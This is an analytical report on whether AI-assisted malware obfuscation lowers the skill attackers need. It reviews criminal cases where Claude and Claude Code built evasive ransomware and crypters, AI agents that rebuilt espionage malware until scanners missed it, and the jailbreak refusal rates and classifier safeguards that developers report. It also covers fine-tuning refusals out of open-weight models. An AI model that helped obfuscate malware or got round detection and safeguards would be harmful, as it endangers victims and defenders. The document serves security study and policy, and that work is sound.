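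Commercial interests may lead security companies to overstate or understate the threat from AI attacks. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* says these companies rush to present narrow demonstrations as the first AI attack of some kind. They also have an interest in reporting that their products stopped everything. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Andy Piazza, who heads the team's threat intelligence, acknowledges that AI attacks have been more prominent in the media than in reality, but he expects that to change as more attackers adopt the technology.

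These counting methods are also especially likely to miss obfuscated code. Unit 42 searched for its 405 samples by hash, which finds only exact copies. If a criminal had a model rewrite the same malware for each of 1,000 victims, and one victim uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a search for that file would find at most one of the infections. Arctic Wolf's rules would also miss the rewritten code if it had no telltale comments or file names. Security products might still stop every copy based on its behavior, but the companies would record it as ordinary malware.

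## Whether AI obfuscation lowers the skill attackers need

Finding AI-written malware on a victim's computer doesn't show that the attacker needed AI to make it. Warnings about AI obfuscation often combine three claims: novices can now do what they couldn't before, skilled attackers work faster, and defenders face more samples that look different from one another. Each can be true without the others. For example, one expert with an automated system could produce thousands of new variants without any novice becoming more capable, while a novice who learns to obfuscate one program adds only one sample.

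To test the claim about novices, researchers would give the same task to two groups of unskilled people, one with a language model and one with a search engine and the usual free tools, and count how many in each group produced a program that still worked and that a detector missed. To test the claim about speed, they would have to time experienced people doing comparable jobs with and without AI. The claim about samples, which does not concern skill, would require several years of figures on how many samples matched no known malware family and how many hours analysts spent on them. A rise in uploads to VirusTotal would not be enough, since many uploaded files are not attacks.

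### What attackers could do without AI

Uplift is the gain over existing tools, and existing obfuscation tools are good. UPX and JavaScript Obfuscator are free and require almost no programming knowledge. Cîrstoiu and Heng found JavaScript Obfuscator more reliable than the language model they compared it with. Virus writers could use a mutation engine written by someone else as early as 1992.

Criminals sell packing tools, which they call crypters, and will pack a customer's program for a fee, so attackers can buy obfuscation without having the skill to do it themselves.

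Past counts of obfuscated malware, such as Symantec's count of polymorphic viruses in 1996, are weak evidence of how well obfuscation worked. Even a complete count of packed files would show only how many attackers had a packer, not how often it got their malware past a security product.

Suppose a free packer turns one program into 100 working copies, and a scanner misses 20 of them. A language model then rewrites the same program 100 times. Sixty of the rewrites work, and the scanner misses 24 of those, so the model has given the attacker only four more usable copies than the packer did. If the attacker needs a day to find out which rewrites work, the packer may still be the better choice. Akil and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind in *LLMalMorph* and found only marginal improvements over an existing tool, even after an expert had repaired the model's code.

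Free packers leave traces that defenders recognize, and an attacker who wanted to avoid those traces had to write an obfuscator or pay someone who could. A language model might give a novice working malware variants that don't look like the output of any known tool. This ability is much narrower than obfuscation in general, and it is what the evidence needs to show.

### A ransomware seller who relied on Claude

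The best-known case of a novice selling AI-built malware comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The report describes a UK-based seller, active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, who used Claude to develop ransomware with features for avoiding detection. According to Anthropic, the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or evasion features, or to fix complex faults, without the model.

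Anthropic describes a seller who asked $400 for ransomware and $800 for a kit that added a console for managing victims. The most expensive product, at $1,200, was a crypter, a tool meant to hide Windows programs from security products. The seller advertised it as fully undetectable and evidently expected criminals to pay more for hiding a program than for ransomware. Anthropic doesn't report how many people bought the crypter or whether it evaded any security product.

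Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the technical barrier to developing such malware. The case supports this conclusion for the seller, if Anthropic judged the seller's skill correctly. Anthropic had to infer that skill mainly from the seller's requests to Claude, and people also ask models to do things they could do themselves. Much less changed for the buyers, who could already buy ransomware and crypters from skilled developers and now had one more supplier.

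In another case from the same Anthropic report, a criminal used Claude Code in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Among many other tasks, the agent made obfuscated versions of an existing networking tool, and it suggested other approaches when the first attempts to avoid detection failed. An ordinary packer doesn't offer suggestions, so a novice whose packed file is detected has to work out what to try next. Anthropic doesn't say how well the later attempts worked.

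### What attackers ask models to do

A later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted the activity by MITRE ATT&CK category. In 64.7 per cent of the accounts, or about 538, the users had sought help with obfuscated files or information, a category that also includes packing. Only the development of malware and other tools was more common.

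This is good evidence that attackers want help with obfuscation, but it doesn't measure how much the model adds to what they could already do. Some of the 538 may have asked Claude only because it was more convenient than downloading a tool. The study recorded what people used the model for, but not whether the obfuscated programs worked or escaped detection. The researchers also included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, so the percentage may not hold for all the accounts the company banned, let alone for attackers who use other models.

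Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Techniques for evading defences, including obfuscation, were about equally common among the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring accounts. The high scorers differed in using the model inside networks they had already broken into, for example to move from one computer to another. They describe the other accounts' usual requests as "commodity build-and-obfuscate work". In the second half of the year, attackers shifted slightly from building malware and obfuscation scripts towards tasks inside a victim's network.

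The user's technical sophistication is one component of the risk score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in sophistication therefore account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other components (0.28 squared), so the score should not be read as a measure of skill. Guru and colleagues conclude that a user's skill is a weak predictor of how much help the model might provide.

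Cisco Talos appears to have reached the opposite conclusion. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyses prompt logs, which record users' instructions to AI tools, from attackers' own computers. The attackers had used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini to write malicious software, expand criminal operations or look for vulnerabilities. Biasini finds that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Novices got malicious projects to work, but the projects had few functions, and the novices could do little to update or improve them. Skilled attackers did much more with the same kinds of tool.

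The two findings are compatible because Anthropic scored how worrying the use of its model was, while Talos looked at what the attackers managed to build. A novice can receive a lot of help and still end up with a poor program. Talos's evidence bears more directly on skill, but it comes from attackers careless enough to leave their logs where a security company could get them, so it probably under-represents the most careful attackers, who may also be the most skilled.

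Biasini's finding is about malicious software in general, but novices' trouble with updates matters particularly for obfuscation, because an attacker needs a new version of a program once a security company has a signature for the old one. Someone who got one variant working by luck may not be able to make the next one.

### Trials with novices

A randomised trial can show what the same people would have achieved without AI, which case reports and logs can't. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned one from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI.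 The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They did not cover obfuscation, so the trial provides only indirect evidence about it.

The participants had to carry out three attacks from start to finish. Hardly anyone completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds. These gains were generally not statistically significant. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 people, and 18 percentage points would amount to seven people.

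The trial was too small to confirm or rule out that AI made a difference. The seven extra successes among 39 novices were not statistically significant, but a similar effect among thousands of would-be criminals would matter a great deal.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished, and AI may have affected who finished.

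AI helped beginners most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the models gave beginners some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If this pattern held for obfuscation, the uplift might be smaller, because free packers already make it easy to start. Beginners struggle later, when a security product recognises the packer and they need an alternative.

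The models of 2025 answered questions, and participants carried out the steps themselves. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts without any real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

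The follow-up largely supersedes the trial's cautious result. Sperisen and colleagues didn't test a new group of novices, but their inference that beginners could do the same is reasonable because the prompts required no expertise. They conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code now has access to attacks that even fairly technical people could not carry out with the chatbots of 2025.

But no defender was watching the systems in these challenges, so the agents had no reason to hide anything. The results show that novices can use an agent to break into a vulnerable, unguarded computer, but they don't show whether novices can stay hidden on a guarded one. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, who could detect and respond to an attack.

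The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, in a three-day security contest with 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. In RAND's trial, by contrast, the estimated gains were larger for novices. However, the contest wasn't randomised, so the teams with agents may have differed from the others in more than their tools.

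The experts' advantage could come partly from how they use the models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) observed people solving challenges at an in-person contest. Experts wrote detailed, technical prompts, while novices wrote poor ones that led to errors, and people with less expertise often repeated a request hoping for a better answer. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), however, found that an AI agent helped novices get started by giving them a structure to follow. RAND's follow-up suggests that good prompts matter less once an agent can plan the work itself, at least when the goal is clear and the agent can check whether it has succeeded.

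A novice may not be able to tell whether an obfuscated program still works correctly. For example, the faulty version of the tax function charged 5 per cent instead of 20. A programmer who knew what the function was for would test it with a realistic price and see the mistake, but someone who had only asked for "a version that looks different" might only check that it ran. An agent can also write the tests, which would remove much of this difficulty, but nobody in these trials measured how often a novice with an agent ends up with a correctly rewritten program.

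### Faster and cheaper attacks

Evidence that AI speeds up skilled attackers is easier to find, though much of it concerns attacks in general rather than obfuscation. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows but relied heavily on Claude to write malware with evasion features. Samples appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic gives no comparable figure from before the developer used Claude, so it isn't clear how much time the model saved.

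The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported on a much larger number of attacks. Its November 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Developers originally made these frameworks to test defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors since September.

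The NCSC said the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. It also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capabilities beyond those they would typically have. The frameworks' advantages can make an attack much more dangerous even if none of its steps is new.

These attacks provide little evidence about obfuscation because the attackers made little effort to hide. The NCSC describes the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may put more emphasis on stealth. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. For now, many attackers seem to do well enough against poorly protected organisations without concealing their tools.

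The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale. An earlier NCSC assessment judged that capable open-weight models probably make it easier for both attackers and defenders to build specialised AI tools. That would matter for obfuscation, since anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model for it, but the assessment doesn't discuss obfuscation specifically.

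*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's review considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency also expects defenders to keep their structural advantage, because they control their own systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The NCSC sees a lot of confidential evidence, but these are still forecasts.

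### Malware rebuilt whenever a product detected it

The clearest real case of AI helping malware evade signatures involves a highly skilled group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation, consistent with the group Midnight Blizzard, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared the new version for use. The human operators mainly adjusted the instructions for this process.

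A simple calculation shows why the speed of rebuilding matters. Let s be the time defenders need to detect a new version by signature, and r the time attackers need to replace it. If the attackers always have one version in use, the share of time for which it goes undetected is

U = s / (s + r)

Suppose defenders need 24 hours. If attackers take a week (168 hours) to produce a replacement, U is 24/192, or 12.5 per cent. If they take one hour, U is 24/25, or 96 per cent, so the defenders' signatures are useless nearly all the time even though the defenders are no slower.

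Ször and Ferrie described defenders as usually the faster side in the age of polymorphic viruses. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", AI has now "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Its account omits how many versions the agents made, how long each took and how long each remained undetected, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the formula. It also doesn't separate obfuscation from other changes to the malware.

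The formula also shows the limit of this strategy. A product that recognises what the malware does can catch a new version as soon as it acts, which makes s, and therefore U, almost zero however fast the attackers rebuild. The agents in this case may also have evaded behavioural detection, but Anthropic's conclusion refers to static detection. The group also had some of its malware block security updates on infected computers so that new signatures would not arrive, so it evidently still regarded signatures as a threat.

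None of this shows that a novice could do the same, because people with experience of espionage designed the process, chose the targets and corrected the agents' instructions. But once one group has automated a process, others can adopt it. In the same report, Anthropic writes that hacktivists and individual criminals now sustain campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, and that public frameworks reproduce much of the automation. The company chose its most notable cases for the report and says they aren't typical. Its claim about hacktivists and criminals also concerns whole attacks, and obfuscation is only one part of those.

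### Whether obfuscation was ever the obstacle

On this evidence, obfuscation arguably never held many attackers back. Free packers existed, criminals could buy better ones, and the attacks that the NCSC saw multiplying in late 2026 were noisy. Novices usually lack other things, such as a way into a network, knowledge of what to do there and a way to make money from stolen data. If AI supplies those, there may be far more attacks even if obfuscation doesn't improve. Behavioural detection also still works when only the code changes, and Unit 42's products flagged all 12 of the AI-linked samples it found on customers' computers.

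This argument is strong for the most basic obfuscation. It is weaker for organisations that rely mainly on scanning files, and in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, even products with behaviour monitoring did not flag most of the test programs. Attackers also seem to consider detection a problem, judging by the requests in Anthropic's study and the price of the crypter.

The opposing argument is that attackers no longer need to be skilled at obfuscation if a model can rewrite code cheaply, correctly and in varied ways. If a model can produce variants without the traces of a known tool for less than a dollar each, as in the experiment by Hortea and colleagues, many more people can obtain them. Clustering failed to group most of the deliberately varied code in that experiment, so such variants could also take up analysts' time.

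Security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, published on Schneier on Security, that people who spend years acquiring a dangerous skill usually acquire a professional conscience too, and that AI gives the skill to people without those years of training. This argument fits obfuscation less well than other parts of an attack, because packers and mutation engines have let attackers obfuscate code without having the skill themselves for decades. It applies better to tasks a packer can't do, such as responding sensibly when a security product detects the packed file.

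Much depends on whether the obfuscated program still works. Heavy rewriting broke many programs in the published experiments, though mostly with models that are now old. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working programs for Hortea and colleagues, but they supplied the specification and the tests, which takes skill. If current AI agents can also write those, a novice could get working variants without understanding them. Skilled people can already automate the cycle of detection and rebuilding, as the Russian group did with its agents, so the remaining barrier for novices may be setting up such a system, which someone else can do once and share.

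The two arguments also apply to different victims. A large company with behaviour monitoring and staff who respond to its alerts may notice little change from better obfuscation. A small firm that depends on a file scanner could become easier to attack even if no novice learns anything new, because the criminals who already target it can replace their malware more often. The security companies that serve both will have to process the extra samples, which could take up their analysts' time even when the AI obfuscation fails to protect the attacker.

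## Safeguards at model developers and choices about publication

When a criminal uses a commercial model to rewrite malware, the company that runs the model can intervene. It can train the model to refuse, check requests and answers with separate classifiers, close accounts, inspect the data customers submit for fine-tuning, and reserve some abilities for people whose identity it has verified. These measures all depend on telling malicious users from honest ones, which is unusually hard when they ask for obfuscated code.

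### The same request from honest and malicious users

Suppose a user submits the tax function and asks for a version that is hard to read. The user may be protecting a shop's software, and the model has no reason to refuse. If the same request came with a program that encrypts every file it finds, the code would be suspicious, though a security tester might have permission to use it. A short extract may not reveal what the whole program is for.

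Whether Anthropic allows someone to obfuscate code with Claude depends mainly on purpose and permission. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits creating or distributing malware, and bypassing monitoring tools or security software without authorisation. The rules on computer systems don't mention obfuscation, so a company may use Claude to obfuscate its own app, though a criminal may not use it to obfuscate ransomware. Anthropic exempts legal security research on systems whose owner has agreed to it, but a model or classifier can't tell from the code whether the owner has agreed.

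Even an accurate classifier would block many honest users if malicious requests were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 obfuscation requests are malicious, and a classifier blocks 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would block 90 malicious requests and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests would be honest. Anthropic therefore tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

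### Refusals and classifiers

Developers try to teach models to tell malicious requests from legitimate ones by training them on examples. In 2025, OpenAI trained its coding model codex-1 to refuse malware development, using synthetic prompts, code and working environments. The examples included ambiguous cases so that the model would not refuse too many legitimate requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how a much stronger model responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. The model refused 91.5 per cent of the jailbreaks about cybersecurity, compared with 59.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, and the score covers cybersecurity as a whole rather than code obfuscation alone. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded against the model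 alone, which is why OpenAI adds other safeguards.

One of these is a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower model classifies the answer by type of risk and blocks the most dangerous types. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI also looks for warning patterns in the model's internal activity and pauses the answer until another check has assessed it. OpenAI's examples of what it blocks for users without vetted access include large-scale vulnerability research and exploit chains, but not obfuscation.

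Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SC Media reports that its two-stage safeguards blocked cybersecurity tasks or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that these safeguards reduced Fable 5's performance on such tasks to about the level of Opus 4.8. This withholds the most advanced skills but may make little difference to obfuscation, since even the older Opus 4.6 wrote varied, working programs for Hortea and colleagues. Much therefore depends on Opus 4.8's own safeguards against obfuscation.

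Strict safeguards also obstruct defenders. Anthropic admitted, according to CyberScoop, that Fable 5's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the restrictions on risky exchanges but let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. In the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by users it has not verified.

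### Accounts and fine-tuning jobs

A series of requests can reveal more than a single request. A company that obfuscates its app before each release behaves differently from someone who wants a new version whenever a security product detects the last one, as the Russian group's agents did. OpenAI automatically reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, and people then review some of them. It can then monitor a user more closely, have the model refuse most dual-use requests, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or close the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label each customer's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

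OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". Such action also tends to come late. Most of the accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues had sought help with obfuscation or packing before Anthropic banned them, and a ban can't take back code that a user has already received. A ban can still interrupt malware that needs the model while it runs, such as PROMPTFLUX.

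When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer can also inspect the training examples before the job starts and test the resulting model before the customer uses it. But the training data may be as ambiguous as a single request. Nikiema and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models on harmless Java programs and their obfuscated versions, and an honest software company might request the same job. Rejecting all such data would stop legitimate work and research. A developer that accepts the data can still monitor what customers ask the fine-tuned model to do, provided the model stays on its servers.

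### Vetted access for defenders

Developers can reduce false alarms by finding out who is asking. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* distinguished prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from dual uses, such as developing tools for security tests. Claude blocked both by default, but professionals could apply for adjusted restrictions on dual uses.

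By December, this programme had three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* places malware analysis in the lowest, Defense Access, which is open to individuals as well as organisations. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and usually wait about two days. Red Team Access covers developing offensive tools and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. A team that rewrites malware to test a client's detectors would probably need Red Team Access, while a company protecting its own app may not need the programme at all.

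By default, approval covers only an organisation's internal work. Security companies mostly analyse malware for customers, so they need separate approval for each such service. They can also apply to offer defensive products in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, which may be a problem for an analyst with a client's confidential files. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic may also turn down an organisation because of the legal environment it operates in, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so it will turn away some genuine malware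 analysts.

OpenAI's rules come closer to separating reading obfuscated code from writing it. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), verified defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or reverse-engineer compiled programs, but the safeguards still block stealth and the deployment of malware. This distinction makes sense if reading hostile code mostly helps defenders and hiding it mostly helps attackers. It fits commercial software protection less well, because there a company obfuscates its own product and a would-be copier wants to read it.

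OpenAI measured how much verification changes GPT-6 Astra's completion rate on various security tasks by comparing the model under its default safeguards with the model under Daybreak Blue, an access level for verified defenders.

| Task | Default safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating that a vulnerability can be exploited | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

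With Daybreak Blue, the model also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. But it fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests in a broader test that went beyond the programme's intended scope. OpenAI can therefore allow some kinds of security work without allowing all of them, at least in its own tests. None of these figures is specific to malware analysis or obfuscation.

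Malware analysts could benefit a lot from access to GPT-6 Astra, because it solved 99.2 per cent of OpenAI's reverse engineering challenges when the company counted the best of four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 per cent.

### What changes when the weights are open

None of these controls is reliable once the weights are open, because the developer cannot see how people use the model or recall copies of it. The developer's most important decision therefore comes before release, when it has to estimate what others could turn the model into.

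*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, which it released that August. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. The OpenAI researchers considered this inadequate because an attacker could train the refusals away, and they confirmed that further training reduced refusals to nearly zero without making the model less capable.

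They then tried to make gpt-oss as good as possible at biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could improve an existing model but not build one like it from scratch. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking contests, including some in reverse engineering, and tested it on professional-level challenges and five simulated networks.

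The training helped very little. The model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It remained weaker than o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of early 2025, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints, so that test could not show whether the training helped.

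Wallace and colleagues give plausible reasons for the small gain. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, and its earlier training had already covered such general skills. Other methods, including repeated sampling at each step, added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but on a live network the attempts would probably attract attention.

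### Why the result does not settle the risk from obfuscation

The study did not test obfuscation, and its result may not apply there, because breaking into a network requires a long series of decisions, while rewriting a function is a short task whose result a program can test. Fine-tuning also made a bigger difference in some of the narrower experiments, such as the one by Nikiema and colleagues. A worst-case test for obfuscation would require training a model specifically to obfuscate code, then checking whether its output both worked and evaded detectors.

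The comparison with o3 is also out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. By September it had placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The security company Irregular also tested Astra and found average success rates of 100 per cent on its vulnerability and network challenges but 52 per cent on evasion. Evasion can include many ways of avoiding detection besides obfuscation, but the lower score is another reason not to assume that a model that is good at breaking into systems is also good at hiding.

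Kimi K3's results in the experiment by Doria and colleagues suggest that open models have advanced too. The tests on gpt-oss can't replace tests on the open-weight models of 2026, which have different abilities and may respond differently to fine-tuning.

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss also relied on a comparison with existing open models. This is a sensible way to measure what a release adds, though the researchers fine-tuned only their own model and so underestimated what attackers could do with the others. Such comparisons can also justify a long series of small increases in attackers' capabilities. If each of ten releases made attackers 5 per cent more capable than the previous one, they would end up about 63 per cent more capable. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

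They also suggest developing models that resist retraining for harmful tasks. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the original training data, as OpenAI partly did with biology. Leaving out material on obfuscation could make models less useful to defenders, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to help an analyst read obfuscated code as to write it.

### What researchers publish

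Researchers who study obfuscation face the same decision on a smaller scale. Mohseni and colleagues limited the original samples in MetamorphASM to twenty lines, partly to reduce the risk of misuse, and released the dataset and code so that others could study the threat. The risk was already low because the samples came from ordinary software, and the limit makes the dataset less useful to defenders, who can't run such short fragments.

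OpenAI released the original gpt-oss but withheld the versions it had fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of the training, arguing that openness about the process was worth the little help it would give attackers. Outsiders can read how the researchers reached their conclusion but can't test the same models or find out whether a better method would have produced a stronger one.

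Other developers have released complete tools, and attackers have adopted some of them, including Obfuscator-LLVM and the attack frameworks that the NCSC described. It is unknown how many of those attackers would have managed without them.

The strongest argument for openness is that other people can check the results. With the programs and tests, another group could test whether the rewritten code works and repeat the experiment on a newer model. Defenders can also use published variants to retrain their detectors. Open-weight models are useful to analysts who can't get vetted access.

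The argument for restraint is that defenders benefit at different speeds. A large security company may retrain its classifier within days of a release, while a small firm relies on whatever its antivirus product detects. An attacker needs only one method that works against that product. Researchers also can't withdraw a tool once people have copied it.

Researchers can publish results without publishing everything that produced them. When GPT-6 Astra found software vulnerabilities, OpenAI reported them to the maintainers and withheld the technical details while systems might remain unpatched. Obfuscation has no single maintainer who can fix it, but researchers could similarly give working variants to security companies before publishing, and let other qualified groups repeat the experiment under supervision. Little would be lost by withholding a model trained to evade one product, because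 that product's maker needs the model most and can receive it privately. Withholding a dataset of harmless programs and well-known transformations would prevent little misuse and make the results harder to check.
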